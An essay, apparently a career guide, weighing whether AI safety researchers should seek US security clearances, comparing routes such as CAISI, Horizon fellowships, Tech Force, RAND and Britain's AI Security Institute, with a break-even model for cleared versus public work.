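One experienced policy professional at the 2021 talks advised people considering US policy careers to keep a low profile online and to think hard about anything that could slow down a clearance. People who wanted to blog could use a pseudonym. The professional reasoned that an opinion or affiliation that seems harmless today may become a liability later.

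The 80,000 Hours review of 2026 gives nearly the opposite advice. It recommends becoming known for understanding policy by writing online about AI policy, going to conferences and meeting people in the field.

The 2021 warning about affiliations looks prescient after the 2026 attacks on effective altruism (EA). But people involved in the talks also encouraged newcomers who shared EA's aims to join its community in Washington, the kind of tie critics now look for. Even cautious advisers couldn't predict which affiliations would cause trouble five years later.

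The two recommendations are mostly about different kinds of writing, so they conflict less than they seem to. The speaker in 2021 worried about posts that people would later regret. 80,000 Hours wants its readers to publish competent policy analysis, which an investigator is unlikely to mind and an employer may value. How much public writing helps also depends on the job.

Think tanks ask for writing samples, and the 2021 talks also advised technical people to publish something, even on a blog, to show that they care about policy. For political appointments, by contrast, the White House personnel office looks at candidates' party affiliation and public statements and tries to test their loyalty to the party, according to *Considerations around career costs of political donations*.

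| Type of job | Likely effect of public writing |
|---|---|
| Think tank | Helps a lot, since writing is most of the job |
| Congressional office | Clear policy analysis helps, but attacks on one party can close its doors |
| Unclassified model testing | Published technical work is good evidence of skill |
| Cleared technical work | Technical papers help, but posts about drug use or in favour of leaking can do serious damage |
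| Political appointment | Depends heavily on which party is in power and what the candidate has said about it |

The 2021 advice has little to offer a researcher who has published for ten years, because going quiet won't make them obscure, though they can still decide what to write next. The advice makes more sense for a student who might want any of these jobs, but even a student should publish something. A technical candidate with no published work is hard to distinguish from hundreds of others, and a few careful papers carry little risk. Pseudonyms offer less protection than the speaker suggested, because an embarrassing secret account can itself become a vetting problem.

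Advisers mostly agree on practical preparation. They tell people not to use illegal drugs and not to lie during vetting. One speaker's rule of thumb in 2021 was at least a year without marijuana and five years without harder drugs. 80,000 Hours suggests keeping a record of ten years of addresses and foreign travel dates, with the name of someone who can confirm each address. Careers in Government publishes similar advice from an association of international affairs schools, which recommends noting the dates of the first and latest contact with each foreign acquaintance. These habits take little effort, so a researcher can adopt them before deciding whether to apply.

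### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government AI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, argued that clearances would matter. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of project to build superhuman AI. He expected the core researchers to move into a secure facility, where the most important work would happen.

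He had two main reasons. He thought private companies couldn't protect their models and research secrets from Chinese spies without the government's help, and that officials wouldn't leave the technology to a start-up once they understood how much military power it would bring. The companies might join more or less voluntarily and work with the government much as defence contractors do.

If he is right, a safety researcher without a clearance could lose access to the most advanced models when safety work on them matters most. Someone who waited for the project to begin might spend months in vetting while others made the early decisions.

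Aschenbrenner's forecast looks partly right so far, though his deadline hasn't passed. Officials test models in secret, and the NSA offers to help companies vet staff and protect data centres. NSPM-11 also gives the Energy Department a role in commissioning new high-security computing facilities, according to Horizon. But at the end of 2026 private companies were still training the leading models with their own staff, and the government had announced no plan to take over that work.

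Even if the forecast comes true, it is a weak argument for joining the NSA now. A government project would need people who already know how to build and study the best models, and most of them work at the companies. The government would have good reason to sponsor their clearances and speed up their vetting. A safety researcher at a leading company might therefore have a better chance of joining the project than an analyst at an agency that turned out to have no part in it. The main exception is researchers who aren't US citizens, because a secure project might exclude them wherever they worked.

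It is sensible to stay eligible for a clearance by avoiding illegal drugs and keeping good records. Aschenbrenner had a financial interest in people taking his view of AI seriously, because he founded an investment firm based on it. But unlike most career advisers, he made specific, dated predictions that people can check.

### Do AI safety researchers misjudge intelligence agencies?

The forum post *EA is underestimating intelligence agencies and this is dangerous* argues that effective altruists wrongly assume intelligence agencies are incompetent and harmless. Its best argument is that turnover leads outsiders to judge a whole agency by its weakest parts. People often leave badly run offices, so outsiders mostly meet former employees of those offices. Offices with interesting work and good managers keep their staff, who say little.

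The post is speculative and says there is little good data. One commenter objected that a paper it cites doesn't support its claim that accurate lie detectors might be close. But the turnover argument is plausible, and it also applies to career advice. A former analyst who complains that the agency ignored its experts may be right about one office and wrong about another. Candidates should try to speak to people who have worked on the team they would join, as far as those people can discuss it.

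The argument leaves open whether a safety researcher should join. More capable agencies could make good use of an AI expert, but they could also do more damage with the expert's work. The author's main concern is that an agency might act against people whose advocacy gets in its way, such as opponents of risky virus research. Someone who shares that concern might want more safety-minded people inside the agencies, or prefer to stay well away from them.

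A commenter suggested that 80,000 Hours run a special programme to place "commited utilitarians" in national security jobs. Such a programme would probably backfire today, since critics already accuse effective altruism of quietly placing its people in government.

### The case for outside pressure

Research on AI safety doesn't reduce risk until someone acts on it, and some AI safety advocates think the field has too few people making its case in public. *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, Dickens's report for the research group Rethink Priorities, reviewed 34 areas of work and identified 77 organisations. One of its main findings was that communication and policy advocacy aimed at getting measures adopted are neglected.

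In its 2026 review, 80,000 Hours likewise regards implementation as the bottleneck, but it emphasises the officials who turn proposals into rules, while Dickens emphasises the advocates who persuade governments to want those rules. Rethink Priorities commissioned Dickens's review to find gaps that new projects could fill, so it doesn't show that a given researcher would do more good as a campaigner than as an official.

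In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, put policy and public communication ahead of its technical research because it thought the research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, called for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

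On this view, a cleared job is at best a distraction. No NSA evaluator can order a worldwide halt, and no president is likely to seek one until the public and Congress take the danger seriously. Soares also argued in 2025 that people who work in AI policy should state their fears plainly, because in his experience officials respond better to frankness than to hints. He was relying on his own experience and had a book to promote, but if he is right, the usual advice to sound moderate has a drawback that career advisers rarely consider.

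There are two good objections to relying on outside campaigns. First, campaigners need evidence, and the government and the companies hold more and more of it privately. Campaigners can cite published experiments, but they can't tell whether the newest models are more dangerous than the public ones. Second, if a campaign persuades the government to restrict AI, officials will need people who can determine which models are too dangerous and check that companies comply. Those people would be hard to recruit quickly if every safety researcher had spent the previous five years campaigning.

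Judging by the history of weapons policy, outside pressure works better when leaders have already rejected an expert's advice, and inside advice works better when they are still undecided. How much either approach adds depends on how many people are already doing it. A gifted public speaker with no interest in testing models should probably take the campaigners' advice, but an excellent evaluator who dislikes public argument would add little to a campaign.

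### Accounts from people who made the choice

AI safety researchers who took or refused cleared jobs seem to have written very little about how it turned out. People in these jobs may need approval to speak, which is partly why the organisers of the 2021 talks found it hard to get speakers from government. Someone who declined an offer has less to describe and may not want to annoy an agency they could apply to again.

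Jason Matheny's career is encouraging because his interest in human extinction didn't prevent him from reaching senior national security roles. He published a paper on reducing the risk of extinction in 2007, and later directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. He then worked in the White House and went on to lead RAND. But his career is exceptional, and he rose before officials began attacking effective altruism by name.

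The published accounts of government work cover daily life more than influence. 80,000 Hours quotes Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who described days that went without warning from very busy to almost unimaginable pressure. His description is useful to someone deciding whether they could stand the job, but it doesn't show whether access to classified information changed what he thought or what the government did.

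### What nobody has measured

None of this advice is based on a comparison between researchers who took cleared jobs and similar researchers who worked elsewhere. 80,000 Hours talked to mid-level and senior officials, who had stayed long enough to be promoted. People who left after two years in an office that ignored them would probably have been less positive.

The advisers also give no figures for how many AI safety researchers have applied for clearances, how many the government refused, or how many gave up while waiting. They don't show how much a clearance helped anyone get a later job, or how often someone lost an offer because of a blog post. Their advice to keep a low profile and to become known is based on experience and common sense, not data.

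Some of this would be easy to find out. Horizon could report how many of its fellows needed a clearance, how long they waited and how many were still in government two years later. 80,000 Hours could survey the people it has advised, including those who turned down a cleared job. Neither would require anyone to reveal classified information, and even a few dozen answers would give applicants better evidence than anecdotes.

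## Comparing the options for a particular researcher

Until someone collects that data, a researcher has to compare jobs by what each one requires and allows. Besides jobs at the NSA and CAISI, some roles let people keep a university or company job while they advise an agency, and others let them do classified work without joining the government.

| Route | Who qualifies | Clearance | Main limits |
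|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified testing, as at CAISI | Mostly US citizens | Often none | Company secrets; no published results for now |
| Horizon's Rapid Response Fellowship | Experienced US citizens | Depends on the host office | The host office's rules |
| US Tech Force | Mostly early-career technologists | Depends on the agency | Federal staff rules; two-year term |
| AI National Security Strategic Reserve | Experts outside government | Not yet clear | Not yet clear |
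| Part-time expert appointment | Specialists with outside jobs | Depends on the task | Conflict-of-interest rules |
| RAND or a federally funded research centre | Researchers, with citizenship for cleared projects | For classified projects | Sponsors choose much of the work |
| Cleared post at an AI company | US citizens with a sponsor | Yes | Government and company secrecy |

### Unclassified testing

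The government has few people who can test advanced models. The Institute for Law & AI interviewed people in government, industry, universities and nonprofits for its report *Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025). It found that federal teams with AI security skills, including CAISI's, were typically small and overextended, and that most of the expertise was outside government. A good evaluator could therefore still make a large difference at CAISI, even while the center isn't publishing.

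Researchers can also do unclassified technical work elsewhere. Horizon suggests that DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, may fund work on the robustness and control of AI systems, and cites AI Forge, which DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation, as an example. Horizon also thinks the Energy Department's laboratories could take over some model testing if CAISI's role shrinks. In mid-2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, named the department as one agency that could run tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. A researcher who joins a laboratory to do open science would be well placed to move to those tests later, and the laboratory could sponsor the clearance while the researcher kept publishing.

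### Short tours in federal offices

Horizon designed its AI Rapid Response Fellowship for experienced people who could start soon. Applications closed on 22 July 2026. According to Opportunity Desk, which reposted the terms, applicants had to be US citizens, and Horizon preferred those with a current or past clearance because several possible host offices required one. Horizon also encouraged people who had never held a clearance to apply, and expected that some placements wouldn't need one.

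Horizon's regular fellowship is slower and more open. The next group will train part-time from January to March 2027 and start placements by the summer, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Green card holders can apply, though they may be ineligible for placements that need a clearance. An undated notice on Opportunity Desk lists the pay as $113,000 a year for fellows and $75,000 for junior fellows. Horizon pays them, but the host office directs their work.

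US Tech Force is a much larger government programme. At its launch in December 2025, the government planned to hire about 1,000 technologists on two-year contracts at $150,000 to $200,000 a year, according to Global Government Forum's *US government launches Tech Force to bring in digital talent*. Most would be early in their careers, and some experienced managers would come on leave from companies. Applicants must demonstrate strong technical skills but don't need a degree or minimum experience, according to Fortune (2025).

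The 2026 executive order directs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) to hire more cybersecurity staff through Tech Force. But the programme also covers data modernisation and digital services, so someone who joins to work on AI risk could spend two years on work that may be worthwhile but isn't AI safety, such as repairing a benefits website. Applicants should find out which office and project they would join before they accept.

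Waiting for a clearance could also use up much of the two years. LawAI's *US Tech Force* points out that OPM can recruit people quickly under a special hiring authority, but the agencies still have to hire, onboard and pay them, and clearances can add months. If a clearance takes a year, only half the tour is left for classified work. LawAI recommends interim clearances, but its longer report cites an expert who said that some agencies restrict people with interim clearances so heavily that they can't do much.

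### The AI National Security Strategic Reserve

The reserve could eventually suit researchers who want to help in an emergency without leaving their jobs. In NSPM-11, the White House gave the OPM director 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to "initiate efforts to establish" a reserve of AI experts from outside government. OPM could have met that deadline with a first step such as a planning meeting, without establishing the reserve. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) uses stronger wording, listing "establishing" the reserve among the memorandum's achievements.

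By early December there seemed to be no public way to apply. The memorandum doesn't say whether members will get clearances in advance, how much they will be paid, or whether their employers must take them back afterwards. Small Wars Journal (2026) called the idea novel and untested, and expected trouble with clearance times, intellectual property and competition from private-sector salaries.

LawAI had proposed a fuller version seven months earlier. Under its plan, the government would vet and clear experts before a crisis, train them together, and give them pay and job protection like those of military reservists. They would keep their ordinary jobs until the government called them.

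Vetting people in advance is the most important part of a reserve of experts. LawAI found that even expedited federal hiring routinely takes three to six months, and a Top Secret clearance can take much longer. If a model escaped its developer's control in March, an expert who applied that week might not get access until the following spring. But a reserve with clearances would put lifelong secrecy duties on people who might never be called. Before joining, a researcher whose main work is public should ask whether the reserve has members without clearances.

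### Part-time expert appointments

Part-time appointments already exist, and they are the closest modern equivalent of Richard Garwin's arrangement, in which IBM paid his salary while he advised presidents. LawAI identifies three legal routes that could suit AI researchers:

- Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university, nonprofit or federally funded research centre can lend an employee to an agency for up to two years, with one extension of up to two more. The employee must have worked there for at least 90 days. The employer can keep paying the whole salary. For-profit companies and independent researchers can't take part, but the AI evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research probably could.
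- Agencies can appoint experts and consultants from any employer, including AI companies. They can work occasionally for as long as the agency wants them, paid or unpaid, but can't do the work of regular employees or fill staff shortages. That could exclude routine model testing at an agency that already has a testing team.
- Schedule A, a set of exceptions to normal federal hiring, includes an appointment for urgent needs that lasts 30 days and can be extended once for another 30. Another exception lets university faculty work up to 130 days a year.

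People who expect to work for the government no more than 130 days in a year can often become "special government employees". They face somewhat looser ethics rules and can usually keep their outside salary, even for days they spend on government work.

Conflicts of interest are still a serious obstacle. Criminal law bars even special government employees from working on matters that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. Unvested shares can count as a financial interest. An AI company employee with stock might therefore have to sell it, get a waiver or stay out of any test of the company's models, which are often the models they know best.

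After the appointment ends, former employees can never represent someone else before the government on a specific matter, such as a research programme, that they worked on substantially and in which the government has a stake. LawAI notes that lawyers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology interpret this rule more strictly and tell returning staff that they can't work on the same matter at all. Under that interpretation, a professor who helped an agency design a test might have to give up a related university project. It would be sensible to ask the university's lawyers about this before signing anything.

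Agencies also don't use these appointments much. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, had nine unpaid experts and consultants in fiscal year 2021 and two in each of the previous two years. A researcher who wants a part-time role will probably need an official who wants them in particular and is willing to do the work of getting the paperwork approved.

### Research centres and cleared jobs at companies

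Federally funded research centres are private organisations that work mainly for the government. LawAI says they are probably the government's most accessible source of AI security experts in the near term. They already have contracts with agencies and employ a far higher proportion of cleared US citizens than ordinary companies do. LawAI's examples include MITRE, which tests AI systems; MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which builds AI tools for the Defense Department; and RAND, which studies how to protect model weights. Some universities have similar centres, such as Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, that work for the Defense Department.

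A RAND researcher can publish an open report on protecting models from theft and work on a classified study in the same year. A job like this is probably the best way to combine open and classified work full-time. The researcher would still need approval to publish anything close to the classified study, and the agencies that pay for the studies choose many of the questions. The job may also last longer than a political appointment, since one official can't easily dismiss the whole staff of an outside organisation, although an agency can cancel a contract.

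Cleared jobs at AI companies offer daily work on the newest models, which the government can't easily match. Small Wars Journal describes cleared Anthropic engineers working with the NSA to test commercial models and make them more secure. Contractors can run tests and give advice, but federal rules reserve decisions that require the government's discretion for its own employees. For example, a company engineer could show that a model passes the cyber threshold but couldn't designate it as a covered frontier model.

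The engineer would have to follow both the government's secrecy rules and the company's. They would also have a financial interest in the result if they owned shares, although the rules that restrict federal employees' investments generally don't apply to contractors.

A clearance can help people get jobs with no classified duties. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, advertised a job in Washington paying $150,000 to $240,000 a year. According to an AI-written summary, *US/National Security Specialist*, applicants needed a past clearance and at least three years in US intelligence or defence. Apollo probably wanted someone who understood how officials work and would be trusted by them. That is a benefit of cleared experience, but three years is a long time to spend getting it if the next two years matter most.

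### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain currently separates vetting from secrecy more clearly than the United States does. Its AI Security Institute is part of a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In its job advertisements, the institute has generally required basic identity and criminal-record checks and strongly preferred people who could also pass a counter-terrorism check. Only some posts needed a higher clearance.

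Staff can still publish much of their work. In 2024 the institute released Inspect, its software for testing models, for anyone to use. That November, it and its American counterpart published the results of their joint pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. The institute holds back details that could help attackers, and its staff are subject to Britain's Official Secrets Act, so they have less freedom to publish than professors do. But they can build a public record of their work, and outsiders can criticise their methods.

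The same kind of job in the United States now gives researchers much less freedom to speak publicly. CAISI's staff could publish in 2024 but mostly can't in 2026 because the policy changed, although their vetting didn't become much stricter. Another policy change could reverse this. The British institute also depends on its ministers, so a researcher who moves to London to publish is taking a political risk too, though it looks smaller today.

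British civil service jobs are usually open to Irish citizens and to Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in Britain. This makes the institute a realistic option for many Canadian, Indian and Australian researchers who can't get an American clearance. But vetting usually requires several years of residence in Britain, so a recent arrival may be unable to take some posts.

### When is cleared work worth the wait?

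A simple model can show how much better cleared work has to be to justify applying. It needs six inputs:

- H is the number of months in which the researcher's work matters.
- d is the delay before cleared work starts, in months.
- p is the chance of getting both the clearance and the job.
- w is the value of a month of public work.
- u is the value of a month of cleared work.
- c is the share of w that the researcher loses to self-censorship, both while applying and after a refusal.

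A researcher who stays in public work produces wH. One who applies has a chance p of doing slightly worse public work for d months and then cleared work for the rest, and a chance 1 − p of doing slightly worse public work throughout. Applying is better if:

p[u(H − d) + (1 − c)wd] + (1 − p)(1 − c)wH > wH

Rearranged, this gives the smallest ratio of cleared to public value at which applying pays:

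u/w > (1 − c) + cH / [p(H − d)]

Suppose the delay is 12 months, the chance of success is 60%, and self-censorship reduces the value of public work by 10%. If the work matters for 18 months, cleared work must be worth 1.4 times as much per month as public work for applying to break even. If uncensored public work is worth 1 point a month, not applying yields 18 points. A successful applicant gets 10.8 points during the wait and 8.4 from six months of cleared work, for a total of 19.2. An unsuccessful applicant self-censors for all 18 months and gets 16.2. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average 18.

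These inputs are illustrative and the true success rate is unknown, so this table uses several values of p and keeps the delay and self-censorship the same.

| Months in which the work matters | Required ratio if p = 0.3 | If p = 0.6 | If p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1.40 | 1.15 | 1.07 |
| 18 | 1.90 | 1.40 | 1.23 |
| 15 | 2.57 | 1.73 | 1.46 |

The chance of success matters much more when time is short. With three years available, a researcher with a 30% chance needs cleared work to be 1.4 times as valuable, which seems quite plausible for a good evaluator. With 15 months, the same person needs it to be more than 2.5 times as valuable.

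Self-censorship matters even more. If c is zero, the required ratio is exactly 1 whatever the chance of success, provided any time is left after the delay, so someone who keeps working normally while they wait loses almost nothing by applying. If c is 30%, the required ratio is 2.2 for an 18-month horizon and a 60% chance of success. Most careful policy writing doesn't threaten a clearance, so many applicants could avoid most of this loss by continuing to publish it.

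The model slightly overestimates the harm of a refusal, because in it refused applicants never stop censoring themselves. If they spoke freely again as soon as they were refused, the required ratios at p = 0.6 would fall to 1.08, 1.33 and 1.67 for 36, 18 and 15 months.

It is too optimistic in other ways, because it leaves out the limits on speech that continue after a cleared job ends and treats a new employee as fully useful from the first day. But it also leaves out what the researcher learns and the later jobs that cleared experience could lead to, both of which favour applying. Both u and w should measure what the researcher adds beyond the person who would otherwise do the work. Someone whose policy essays closely resemble ten other people's should give w a low value, even if the essays are excellent.

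The comparison also has only two options. An unclassified government job that starts in four months could easily beat both of them.

### How long will the work matter?

H is the hardest input to estimate because AI experts disagree so much about the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, is among those who expect the fastest progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all its authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a large, deliberate slowdown.

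Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. He gave about a 20% chance that rapid self-improvement would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

If the first forecast is right and a researcher's work stops mattering at the end of 2027, H is about 13 months. With the original inputs, cleared work would have to be worth about three times as much as public work, and a slightly longer delay would leave no time for cleared work. On the second forecast, H could be more than 150 months and the required ratio would be about 1.08. The ratio never falls below 1.07 with these inputs, so extending H from 10 years to 15 hardly changes it, but extending H from one year to two lowers it a lot.

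A researcher's work may stop mattering before or after AI reaches a given level. If the key decisions about who controls advanced AI come earlier, H would be shorter than the forecast suggests. Or governments might need human experts they trust for years after AI surpasses those experts technically. LawAI thought in November 2025 that a national security crisis in which AI played a decisive role was plausible within two to five years. On that view, cleared people could be most useful in 2028 or later.

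Most researchers are unsure how long the work will matter, and they shouldn't plan only for the most likely date. Suppose someone thinks the work is equally likely to matter for 12 months or 60. The required ratio is 1.15, the same as if they were certain of 36 months. The long scenario has more influence on the result because it leaves many more months for cleared work. But if a month of work in the short scenario matters five times as much, because every decision is more urgent, the ratio rises to about 1.3. People with short timelines often believe this, so they have a second reason to prefer work they can start now.

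### Four researchers

The four people below face different odds, delays and costs. The inputs are guesses, and readers should replace them with their own.

| Researcher | p | d | c | Required ratio, H = 18 | Required ratio, H = 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known public critic | 0.3 | 12 | 0.30 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Early-career engineer | 0.7 | 12 | 0.02 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Cyber or biosecurity specialist with a recent clearance | 0.8 | 6 | 0.05 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
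| Non-citizen | 0 | None | Any | Never worth it | Never worth it |

**The public critic** writes a popular newsletter that argues for an international halt to AI development and regularly attacks the administration. The critic could pass vetting, but officials may not want to hire them, so the chance of getting the job is low. Most of the newsletter's value comes from the critic speaking freely, so softening it for a year would lose much of that value. The critic's cleared work probably wouldn't be worth two to four times as much as the newsletter, unless they are also an outstanding evaluator and many other people could write a similar newsletter.

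The critic could refuse to soften anything, which would reduce c to zero. But that would probably lower their chance of being hired, and they would still lose much of their public voice if they got the job. Briefing members of Congress on unclassified evidence would make better use of their skills and reputation.

**The early-career engineer** has good technical skills and a blog that few people read. They give up almost nothing by applying, so even a small advantage for cleared work would be enough to justify it. But a junior employee could get a dull assignment and learn little, a risk the model doesn't capture. Two years at an AI company or a nonprofit evaluator might teach them much more about testing AI systems and make them more useful to the government in 2029.

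The engineer should therefore care more about the team than about the clearance. A Tech Force position in an office that tests frontier models would be excellent, but one spent moving old databases to a new server would be poor even at $200,000 a year. According to a 2026 USAJOBS notice for a technology job, the hiring agency would decide whether a clearance was necessary, so an applicant may have to ask about the assignment and the wait for any clearance.

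**The specialist** already understands an area in which much of the best evidence is classified. Someone who left a cleared job 18 months ago may be able to return much faster than a first-time applicant. According to LawAI, contractors need a new clearance after 24 months without access. Even within that period, a move between agencies can take weeks or months, because agencies don't always accept each other's decisions promptly. A specialist whose 24 months are nearly over has a good reason to decide soon.

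Without a recent clearance, the same person might have a 70% chance and a 12-month delay. The required ratios would still be only 1.16 for 18 months and 1.06 for 36 months. A cyber specialist could probably exceed them at the NSA, where the executive order has created work that closely matches their skills.

The biosecurity specialist's case is less certain, because the new benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. Horizon cites Dean Ball's prediction that AI will soon have an equally sudden effect on biology, but notes that many people are sceptical, partly because biology requires so much laboratory work. A biologist could start with an unclassified project at a national laboratory or a loan from a university, and apply for a clearance when a classified task requires one.

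**The non-citizen** can't get an American clearance, so p is zero and applying isn't worthwhile, however valuable cleared work is. They have no reason to follow advice to keep a low profile for the sake of vetting, at least until citizenship is close. This affects a large part of the field. LawAI cites a White House report which found that 59% of the AI-related doctorates American universities awarded in 2022 went to non-citizens.

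A green card holder who wants government experience could apply for Horizon's regular fellowship and ask for a placement without classified work. Another Schedule A exception lets agencies hire non-citizens when they can't find a qualified citizen, though agencies probably rarely go to that trouble. Universities, nonprofits and AI companies are easier options, and researchers with the right to work in Britain can do government testing at the AI Security Institute and publish their results.

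Some non-citizens will become citizens soon. If citizenship takes two more years and the clearance takes another year, d is 36 months. Even if the work matters for five years and the other inputs keep their original values, cleared work would have to be worth about 1.3 times as much as public work. A good part of that difference would come from three years of cautious writing, so the future citizen should avoid drugs, keep a list of foreign contacts, and otherwise publish as usual.
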